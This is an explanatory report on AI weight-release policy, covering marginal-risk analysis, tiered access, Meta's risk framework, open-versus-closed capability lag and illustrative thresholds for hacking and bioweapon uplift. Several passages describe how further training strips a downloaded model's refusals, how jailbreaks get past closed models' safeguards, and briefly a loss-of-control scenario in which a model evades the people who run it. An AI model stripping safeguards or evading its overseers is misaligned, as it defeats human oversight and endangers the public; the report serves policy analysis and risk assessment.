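# When to withhold AI model weights: the positions of labs, governments, academics and safety advocates

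## Open weights and the parts of a rule for withholding them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has them can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the models through those servers. Since 2023, companies, governments, academic researchers and safety campaigners have argued over which models are too dangerous to publish. Few of them want all models published or all withheld, so they mostly argue about where the limit lies. The argument is hard to follow because people can describe the same limit in different words or use the same words for different limits.

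### What weights are

A language model takes in text, split into fragments called tokens, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. Developers start with more or less random weights, run the model on an enormous number of examples, and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Performance also depends on the architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation) and the training data, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) points out in its 2024 report on open models. But someone who has the finished weights does not have to repeat the training.

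Two models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in August 2025 show how much work that saves. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has about 117 billion parameters, a term that covers the weights and a few similar learned numbers. Training it was very expensive. It took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The finished model fits in a file of some 65 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to copy, and runs on one high-end graphics processor.

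An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Using the weights requires other components, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users can send it requests and receive answers but have no access to the weights.

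People often call open-weight models "open source", but most do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also release the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, does not class the Llama models as open source because Meta, the owner of Facebook, published them under restrictive licences and without training code.

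The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters less to a decision about danger than the dispute over the terms suggests, because a person who wants to repurpose a model needs its weights but not its training data. Licence terms are a weak barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

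### The steps between secrecy and release

Developers have several options between keeping a model private and giving it to everyone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have mostly adapted that scale. Five levels are enough to discuss withholding.

| Step | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
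|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything |
| Limited access | Selected testers, or a small share of users, try the model | Choose the users and end the trial |
| Hosted service | Customers send requests through an app, or from their own software | Watch use, filter answers, close accounts, replace the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers also train a version of their own, which stays on the developer's servers | All of the above, and inspect what customers train on |
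| Download | Anyone runs, copies and alters the model | Publish a newer model |

The image generator Midjourney v7 is a hosted service, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 on its servers, and Meta offers Llama 4's weights for download. Companies have their own labels for these steps. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its rulebook for its most capable models, lists internal, limited and controlled deployment, then closed release and open release, where "controlled" means a trial on a fixed percentage of users. The steps can blur, since a developer may give the weights to a few vetted researchers. Withholding means stopping anywhere short of letting the public download the weights, so a developer may withhold a model's weights and still sell access to millions of people.

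### Why download is different

The developer loses a little control at each of the first four steps and most of what remains at the fifth. Three facts explain this, and every position in the debate starts from them.

Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates that as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Flaws are hard to fix for the same reason. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, but a developer who has published weights can only release a better version and hope people switch. However, the NTIA says that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial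 data centres, which makes legal takedown requests more useful against them than against small ones.

The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, because they run the model on their own or rented machines and no record goes back to the developer. A hospital or a bank may want an open-weight model for this reason, since its data stays under its control. Researchers are working on hidden marks in the weights that would let them trace a released model, but they do not yet know how to make the marks survive modification.

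Finally, further training can remove a model's refusals. Developers teach models to decline harmful requests by adjusting the weights, so anyone who can alter the weights can undo that training, with far less skill, money and computing power than it takes to build a model. Filters and account checks cannot prevent this because they run on the developer's servers and are not part of the download. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

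A partial remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains less harmful knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one result in which this was ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. OpenAI filtered the training data for its two open models in this way, especially for hazardous biology.

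Closed models are not safe by default, either. Users can get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, a practice called jailbreaking. Someone who stole the weights could use them as freely as someone who downloaded an open model, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. But both sides accept the three facts. OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune its open models to bypass their refusals, and that it could not then revoke access. Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, makes the same points about guardrails, monitoring and recall. Even the companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open models, concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

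### Five questions for any rule

Since publication is a one-way step, the debate is about what has to be true before a developer takes it. Anyone who writes a rule for withholding weights has five things to settle:

1. The measure: what do testers or officials measure?
2. The baseline: what do they compare the result with?
3. The tested state: do they test the model with its safeguards, without them, or after hostile fine-tuning?
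4. The consequence: what must the developer do when a model crosses the line?
5. The duration: is the line provisional or permanent?

A rule for withholding weights can use one of four measures, each closer to the harm than the one before and harder to get right. Size is the easiest to measure, because a regulator can count a model's parameters, or the arithmetic operations used to train it, without testing the model. But size is only loosely related to danger, and Özcan and colleagues treat it as an imperfect proxy. The second measure is capability, such as the share of hacking exercises that a model solves. The third is uplift, which testers measure by giving the model to one group of people and not to another, then comparing how far each group gets with a harmful task. Meta uses the fourth, judging whether a model would contribute substantially to a specific catastrophe.

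A baseline can be almost anything that already exists. The NTIA counts a risk against open-weight models only if it is greater than the risk from each of three baselines: closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open-weight models already in circulation. Academic researchers call the additional risk marginal risk. Meta applies a "net new" test, which counts an outcome only if nobody could bring it about today using existing tools without general-purpose AI. A rule-maker may also set an absolute level of danger instead of using a baseline.

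It matters which version of a model a lab tests, because people who download the weights can remove the model's refusals. Testing with safeguards working helps assess a hosted service, where they stay in place, but is a poor guide to the worst that can happen after a download. Meta therefore usually assesses a version from before it has applied safety measures. OpenAI tested its larger open model as released, and then again after deliberately training it towards dangerous skills in biology and hacking.

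When a model crosses a rule's threshold, the consequence can be less strict than withholding it entirely. At the level it calls "high", Meta deploys a model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, and at "critical" it also sets conditions on further development. Other rules might allow a hosted service but bar downloads of the weights, or require a government test before release.

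Duration is an easily forgotten part of a rule for withholding. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but publication cannot be reversed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses a rule under which selected defenders get a model first and the public gets it on a set later date. The head start is worth having only if the defenders have their protection in place before that date, and before serious adversaries get an equivalent model some other way, such as theft or a foreign release. The value of withholding also falls over time. In the paper's baseline case, a well-resourced adversary acquires a substitute at a constant rate of 0.95 a year, so the average wait is 1.05 years and the chance that it has one within a year is 1 − e^(−0.95), or about 61 per cent. The rate is assumed rather than measured, but the curve would have the same shape at other rates.

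### An invented rule

Suppose a government adopts this sentence: *No developer may publish the weights of a model that makes a novice much better at breaking into company networks.*

The rule's measure is fairly clear, but its other parts are missing. It measures uplift for novices at one kind of crime, so a model that helps only experts would pass, as would one that helps only with biological weapons. Suppose officials define "much better" as an improvement of ten percentage points and test a new model by having groups of novices try to break into a practice network. With only a search engine, 10 novices in 100 succeed. With an older open-weight model that is already public and has had its refusals removed, 35 in 100 succeed.

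| State of the new model | Novices who get in | Compared with a search engine | Compared with the older public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its safeguards | 12 in 100 | 2 points more: publish | 23 points fewer: publish |
| Refusals removed | 38 in 100 | 28 points more: withhold | 3 points more: publish |
| After hostile fine-tuning | 55 in 100 | 45 points more: withhold | 20 points more: withhold |

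The same sentence, applied to the same model, can be read in six ways, three for publishing and three against. Even the bottom right-hand verdict can be challenged, because an attacker could give the older model the same hostile training, which might close the gap.

The sentence bars only publication, so the developer could immediately sell the model as a hosted service, with or without monitoring. It sets no end date, but the choice of baseline implicitly determines part of how long the ban lasts. If the baseline is other public models, the ban lapses once a foreign company, for example, publishes an equally capable one. If the baseline is a search engine, the ban stands however many equivalent models are in circulation.

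A longer version that settled all five points might bar publication if, after hostile fine-tuning, the model helps at least ten more novices in every hundred get into the practice network than the best public model does after the same fine-tuning. It might also permit a monitored hosted service and require officials to repeat the comparison every year. Two officials who both support the short version could still disagree about this one.

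### From the Llama leak to the summer of 2026

In early March 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had shared with researchers on request, leaked online. Later that year President Biden signed an executive order that set reporting requirements for advanced AI and commissioned the NTIA's report; President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues recount. In the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched a leading OpenAI model on several benchmarks, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open weights since 2019. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). That July Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the best American ones, set off the dispute in which US companies published their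 letter. During the dispute the Trump administration weighed action against open models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. By 10 August Meta had returned to open models with Muse Glimmer, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

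## Marginal risk: the test proposed by academic researchers

Under the marginal risk test proposed by academic researchers, a dangerous capability counts against publishing a model only to the extent that publication increases the danger people already face. A model that can explain how to pick a lock adds little danger if library books explain it equally well.

The standard definition comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Marginal risk, they write, is the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or from earlier technology such as web search. It is a subtraction:

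marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm under the baseline

The result can be small even when both quantities are large, and it can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers. The definition covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and the paper expressly sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take over.

About half of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities, and others worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which publish, host or promote open models. Several of the 25 had already proposed the idea in a December 2023 policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The idea spread quickly. The NTIA built its 2024 report on marginal risk, and OpenAI compared its open models with those already public. By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous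 edition of the survey cited above, recorded a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what already stands in their way. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

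1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who that person is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate treatment.
2. Establish the existing risk, in a world without open models. People sent scam emails and spread disinformation long before they had language models to help.
3. List the existing defences, again without open models. These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
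4. Give evidence of the marginal risk. The analyst shows what open models add once the existing risk and defences are in the picture. If the baseline is a closed model, its safeguards also need scrutiny.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Defenders can adapt, sometimes by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will learn to use them.

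The researchers tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. They rated the marginal risk as low for one of them, automated searching for security flaws in software. Attackers and defenders already had free tools for this, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at it with an open model. They also gave code with a known flaw to ChatGPT, a closed model, and to Meta's open Llama 2, and both found the flaw.

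That verdict rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The assumption looks weaker now. *Open-weight models*, a list of studies from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. The experiment does not measure marginal risk, because it was run by researchers rather than criminals and a closed model might have done as well. But it suggests that the verdict from early 2024 needs redoing.

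The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Abusers had used photo-editing software for this for years, but open image models made it much easier. Once someone had fine-tuned a model on pictures of a particular person, people with no technical skill could produce images of them. The paper rated the marginal risk as considerable and the plausible defences as hard, but did not conclude that developers should have withheld the models. It judged that stopping their spread was infeasible because many of them run on a phone or a laptop, and recommended targeting the specially adapted versions and the images themselves.

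### What the published studies lacked

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies against the six steps, one for each kind of misuse that people commonly raise against open models. Six were incomplete. The studies most often lacked evidence of marginal risk, the step that matters most to the argument.

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored scam emails | None | Whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems |
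| Malicious software | None | A comparison with online information or with jailbroken closed models |
| Disinformation | None | The cost of spreading posts, which probably outweighs the cost of writing them |
| Biological weapons | None | A comparison with what is already on the internet |
| Scams using cloned voices | Partial | A fuller comparison with closed models and other tools |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | A comparison with closed models and photo-editing software |
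| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Nothing |

The paper cautions that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken. Most of these studies had not set out to compare open models with anything, and one dated from 2019. The scores therefore suggest that nobody had shown the risk to be large, not that the risk was small. This matters for policy because the paper advises governments to consider further measures only once researchers have shown that the marginal risks are significant. Under that advice, anyone who wants to restrict open models has to produce the evidence first.

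More than two years later, researchers had still produced little of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear, citing Kapoor and colleagues. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with these baselines.

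### One model, three verdicts

Suppose that every month 1,000 criminals each try to trick a company into paying a fake invoice. A developer wants to publish a new model that is good at this kind of fraud. Officials will block publication if the model would add more than 50 successful frauds a month. With the model, 200 of the criminals would succeed.

| Baseline | Successful frauds a month under the baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
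|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 50 | 150 | Withhold |
| Best open model already public | 170 | 30 | Publish |
| Best closed model, jailbroken | 180 | 20 | Publish |

As with the invented hacking rule, the baseline settles the verdict.

All three baselines are valid, because each answers a different question. Comparing the new model with web search shows how much AI as a whole has helped fraudsters. Comparing it with the best open model shows what would change if the developer released the weights now. Comparing it with a closed model isolates the effect of releasing the weights instead of selling access.

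New defences can also change the result. Suppose banks begin phoning companies to confirm every new payee, and this stops 70 per cent of the frauds that would otherwise have succeeded. Criminals now commit 15 successful frauds a month with web search and 60 with the new model. The difference is 45, so the model passes even when compared with web search. An analyst who skipped the step on new defences would have blocked its release.

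### Small additions that add up

The main objection to the test is that every release in a series can pass it even if together they add a dangerous amount of risk. In the example, the best open model makes 170 frauds a month possible. Suppose three earlier releases raised that number from 50 to 90, then to 130, then to 170. Each added 40, which is under the limit. The new model adds 30, so it passes too. Together the four releases add 150 frauds a month, three times what officials would accept from any one of them.

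The arithmetic is general. If R₀ is the risk before any release and R₁, R₂ and so on are the risks after each one, then

R₄ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃)

A rule that compares each model with the last one limits the risk each release adds but not the total, which after *n* releases can be almost *n* times the limit. Using closed models as the baseline has the same problem because they improve too. If criminals can jailbreak the best closed model, an open model that always stays a little behind it will always seem to add almost no risk.

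A developer can even raise its own baseline, because each model it publishes becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm a model will do later, and gives DeepSeek's R1 as its example. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still jailbreak a model.

One reply from defenders of the test is that it measures the only thing a developer can affect. The 170 frauds a month will go on whether or not the fourth model comes out, and withholding it prevents only the 30 it would add. This is a good reply for a single company but a weaker one for a government, which can bind all the developers in its territory at once and so has some control over the total as well as the fourth model's addition. A government cannot bind foreign developers, though, and to that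 extent it is in the same position as the company.

Another reply is that defences improve between releases, so risks do not simply accumulate. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as both models and defences develop. If banks learn to catch the frauds that the first model made possible, the risk it added shrinks before later models add more. This helps less with some kinds of misuse. They found that defences against non-consensual sexual images were hard to build, so the added risks there probably do accumulate.

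The method's wording also provides a reply. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to establish the existing risk without any open models, and that baseline does not move each time someone publishes one. An analyst who keeps to it can count the whole 150. The problem arises when a rule-maker uses the newest public model as the baseline, as the NTIA does in one of its three comparisons. So the objection applies to one choice of baseline, though a common one.

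A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Suppose a small company wants to publish a model exactly as good at fraud as the best one already available. Measured against web search, the model adds 120 frauds a month and fails the test, although publishing it would change nothing. A rule could combine the two approaches by setting a limit of 50 for each release and a limit of 100 for all releases since a certain date. In the example, the third model would have failed because it took the total to 120. Officials would still have to decide what to do if a foreign company published that model anyway.

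### How far open models trail closed ones

How quickly the baseline changes depends on the developers of open models. If open models are a few months behind the best closed ones, a capability that a company withholds today will soon be publicly available anyway, and the marginal risk of publishing it will shrink. Several groups have measured this lag in different ways.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that leading open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. AISI tested open models, matched each to the closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

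Testers used two kinds of exercise. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. In the second kind of exercise, a model had to break into a practice network from start to finish without help. The main network has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

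AISI treats the practice networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders that a real company might have. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. In earlier work, it had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long run on a practice network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

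The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It agreed that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, but found its overall abilities closer to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a broader estimate of the lag, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months. This standard is generous, because the open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the estimates made from random resamples of the benchmark results. When the researchers required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

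Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and the leading closed labs do not always release their best models. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* raises a possible bias in the other direction. The first model to pass a given score has often had some luck, so if testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models will get lucky more often and the lag will look longer.

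For hacking alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the results of an index that Epoch AI published in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compares models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It finds that open models lag by about 4.4 months. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model manages 12 hours, the open one manages about seven. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures, which count the days an open model took to reach an earlier closed model's score.

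| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter standard |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall ability; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier closed models' scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

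It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures have fallen since 2025, but Epoch AI's average has risen slightly, from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. In all the estimates, the lag is well under a year, which is shorter than the average wait of just over a year in Commey's calculation.

A short lag limits both the harm a release can do and the benefit of withholding. In the fraud example, publishing the new model adds 30 frauds a month until somebody else publishes one as good. If that takes five months, the total is 150 extra frauds. Withholding the model gains the same five months, which banks could use to prepare. AISI makes this point about hacking and describes the lag as a window for defenders. It also warns against assuming that open developers will keep up. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the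 largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and its July results do not predict whether open models will match them. The lag also depends on companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek continuing to publish, because the baseline would stop improving if they didn't.

### Release in tiers

Marginal risk was never meant to settle on its own whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method offers no way of weighing the benefits of openness against the risks, and that it cannot catch dangers nobody has thought of. Other researchers have tried to write something closer to a rule for release. The clearest attempt is *Beyond the Binary*, in which Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose that developers should open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe to do so. They describe four levels of access:

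| Level | Who gets what | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone downloads the weights | Most models |
| Verified access | Approved researchers download the weights | Advanced models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Researchers use the model in a controlled setting and never hold the weights | Models whose weights are too risky to hand over |
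| No release | Nobody outside | Models that no arrangement makes safe |

Verified access follows the practice in medical research, where bodies such as the UK Biobank share sensitive data with scientists who pass checks and agree to keep it secure. The three lower levels all count as withholding.

The criterion for moving between levels is a safety case, a structured argument in which a developer backs a precise claim about safety with evidence. The UK institute has promoted the idea. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They do not want existing models withdrawn, and think a credible standard would class many of them as low-risk.

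The tiered scheme differs from Kapoor and colleagues' marginal risk test mainly in who has the burden of proof. The marginal risk test allows a model's release unless someone shows that it adds substantial risk, while the tiered scheme requires the developer of an advanced model to show that it is safe before releasing it. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The hypothetical fraud model would pass the marginal risk test when the baseline is the best open model, because it adds only 30 frauds a month to what public models already allow. It could easily fail under the tiered scheme, because a developer can't show that a model is safe by showing that others are almost as dangerous.

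In May 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same month DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, which went on to outscore Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues cite this as evidence that the world needs common standards. Someone applying the marginal risk test could take it as evidence that withholding Opus 4's weights achieved little. The benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot be used to settle which interpretation is right.

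Neither group names a point at which a developer should withhold a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues describe how to measure the added risk but don't say how much would be too much. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models should never be released, and ask whether any level of access will be safe for future models, but they leave safety institutes to define the thresholds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes closer to setting one. It would reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for an open model that overtakes the best closed ones, but a model that passed this scrutiny could still be published.

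## Contribution to a catastrophe: Meta's threshold

Unlike either academic proposal, Meta's rule ties a stated level of danger to a decision about release. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, the company will deploy it only once safeguards have reduced the risk. The rule comes from the second version of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta published on 7 April 2026 to replace a version from February 2025. The same levels cover hosted services and downloads, so the framework has no separate limit for publishing weights. In practice, whether Meta withholds them depends on which safeguards still work after a download.

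### From catastrophe back to capability

Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards. A threat scenario is a course of events that may be enough to cause such an outcome, and an enabling capability is something a model must be able to do for the scenario to work. Testers look for the enabling capabilities. The three rows below show a simplified chain from each of the framework's risk areas.

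| Area | Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenario | Enabling capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or great financial loss become much easier or cheaper | AI helps someone break into a network with typical defences | Planning and carrying out a whole break-in without setting off alarms |
| Chemical and biological weapons | People with low or moderate skills obtain known weapons of medium impact | A small group learns enough science to complete complex laboratory work | Graduate-level knowledge, explained so that a non-expert can follow it |
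| Loss of control | Developers can no longer judge a model's safety before deploying it | New abilities appear faster than the company can test for them | Doing an AI researcher's work unaided |

Meta keeps the detailed steps of each scenario private while it works out how to balance transparency with security. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the reasoning that connects a particular skill to one of the catastrophes on its published list.

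An outcome has to meet four criteria to get onto the list:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody could bring the outcome about today, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to undo it.

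These criteria exclude many harms. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had added considerable risk of sexual images made without consent, but that harm would probably not qualify because it falls well short of what Meta means by a catastrophe. Meta says it uses other safety processes for harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly repair. It also leaves out nuclear weapons for now, on the grounds that the main obstacle to building one is getting the materials, which a model cannot supply.

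Meta's list includes large-scale fraud, but the hypothetical model that added 150 successful invoice frauds a month would probably pass regardless of the baseline, because fraud on that scale is a serious nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

### The three levels

A model is at "moderate or lower" if it has relevant skills but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. It is at "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to one. It is at "critical" if either continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could "uniquely enable" one and no safeguard can prevent that in the planned kind of release.

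Meta defines a substantial contribution as a material factor in an outcome, and a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor. The 2025 version, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), explains that "uniquely enabling" means the scenario would not occur without this particular model.

Suppose a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital network. Without the model, the gang would have needed three times as many people and six more months. The model substantially contributed to the attack because it was a material factor, but it did not uniquely enable the attack because the gang could have succeeded without it. Under the 2025 definition, if a rival's model would have worked just as well, neither model uniquely enabled the attack, however dangerous both were.

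Meta does not define either phrase with a number. In 2025 it said the science of testing was not good enough to give definitive figures for uplift, and left the judgement to senior staff advised by experts. The 2026 version adds figures for some of the tests, but a person still has to decide what counts as a material factor.

### One scale for hosted and downloadable models

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, usually based on tests of the model without its safeguards. Engineers then add safeguards, and the company judges whether the remaining risk is moderate or lower.

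The kind of release matters most at this second stage. Meta assumes that attackers can send requests to a hosted model and use the best available jailbreaks. If the weights are published, it assumes that attackers can also train the model further, and the safeguards have to withstand that too.

This condition is hard to meet because refusals, filters and account checks all fail against someone who can retrain a copy of the model. Filtering the training data holds up better, but it doesn't help if the model has already learned the dangerous material. Read strictly, the framework comes close to requiring Meta to withhold the weights of any model at "high", though Meta never says so.

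The planned release can also affect the first stage. For hacking, Meta assigns a separate level to each kind of deployment. It tests a model for a hosted service with extra tools and software around it. If it is considering publishing the weights, it also fine-tunes the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. The same model can therefore be rated moderate as a hosted service and high as a download.

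Under Meta's definition, a model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario is "critical" only if safeguards cannot contain the risk "in the proposed deployment context". A model could therefore become critical if Meta proposed to publish its weights, and stop being critical if Meta dropped the proposal.

Withholding weights helps less with the third risk area, loss of control, in which a model evades the people who run it. Meta thinks this might be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company, whereas catastrophes involving weapons or hacking are more likely to come from outsiders who misuse a model.

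### Ten attempts at a hacking puzzle

The framework's clearest numerical threshold is for hacking. Testers give the model simple challenges, each with one target and minimal defences, and measure its pass@10, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category of challenge, Meta rates its hacking risk moderate or lower and need not test it further. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and cannot release the model until testers have tried it on harder, more realistic attacks.

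This trigger is more sensitive than it looks. Suppose all the challenges in a category are equally hard and the attempts are independent. If the model succeeds in a share *p* of single attempts, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and the score reaches 75 per cent when *p* is only about 13 per cent. A model that solves 8 per cent of challenges on a single attempt scores about 57 per cent and passes. If fine-tuning raises that 8 per cent to 15, the score becomes about 80 per cent. The same model would then need no further hacking tests as a hosted service but would be provisionally high as a download.

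To confirm a rating of high, testers look for reliable success at much harder tasks, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or writing working attack code for a critical flaw in popular software. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to writing such code for Firefox, although the published fixes had already revealed where the flaws were.

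### Refusal rates and downloaded weights

Meta gives figures for its biological weapons safeguards using BioTIER, a test containing information that could help someone develop such weapons. A model that starts above moderate must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time under ordinary questioning and at least 40 per cent under a typical set of attacks. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them where a model's abilities or type of release increase the risk.

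These figures are modest but make some sense for a hosted service. At 40 per cent, an attacker gets a harmful answer to 60 per cent of requests. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three tries at the same question succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. The company can see repeated tries and close the account, but someone who has downloaded the model can try 1,000 times without anyone noticing.

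The figures' relevance to published weights depends on whether the "typical" attacks include further training, which the example does not specify. If the attacks consist only of clever prompts, the 40 per cent figure is almost irrelevant to published weights, because an attacker who downloads them can train the refusals away. If the attacks include further training, a model that still refused 40 per cent of the time would be unusually robust, but the other 60 per cent of attempts would succeed and the attacker could keep training.

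Refusal rates are also a poor measure because they show how willing a model is to help, which anyone with a copy of the model can change. How much the model knows once it is willing matters more. Meta tests this when it sets the level, as OpenAI does in its own way, but the only figures Meta gives for biological safeguards are about refusals.

### A baseline without AI

Most of the framework compares the world with a given model to a world without advanced AI. The "net new" criterion uses this baseline, as do the hacking and fraud scenarios, which depend on whether a model makes the crime much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities". A competitor's earlier release of a similar model therefore does not make a dangerous model acceptable under this baseline.

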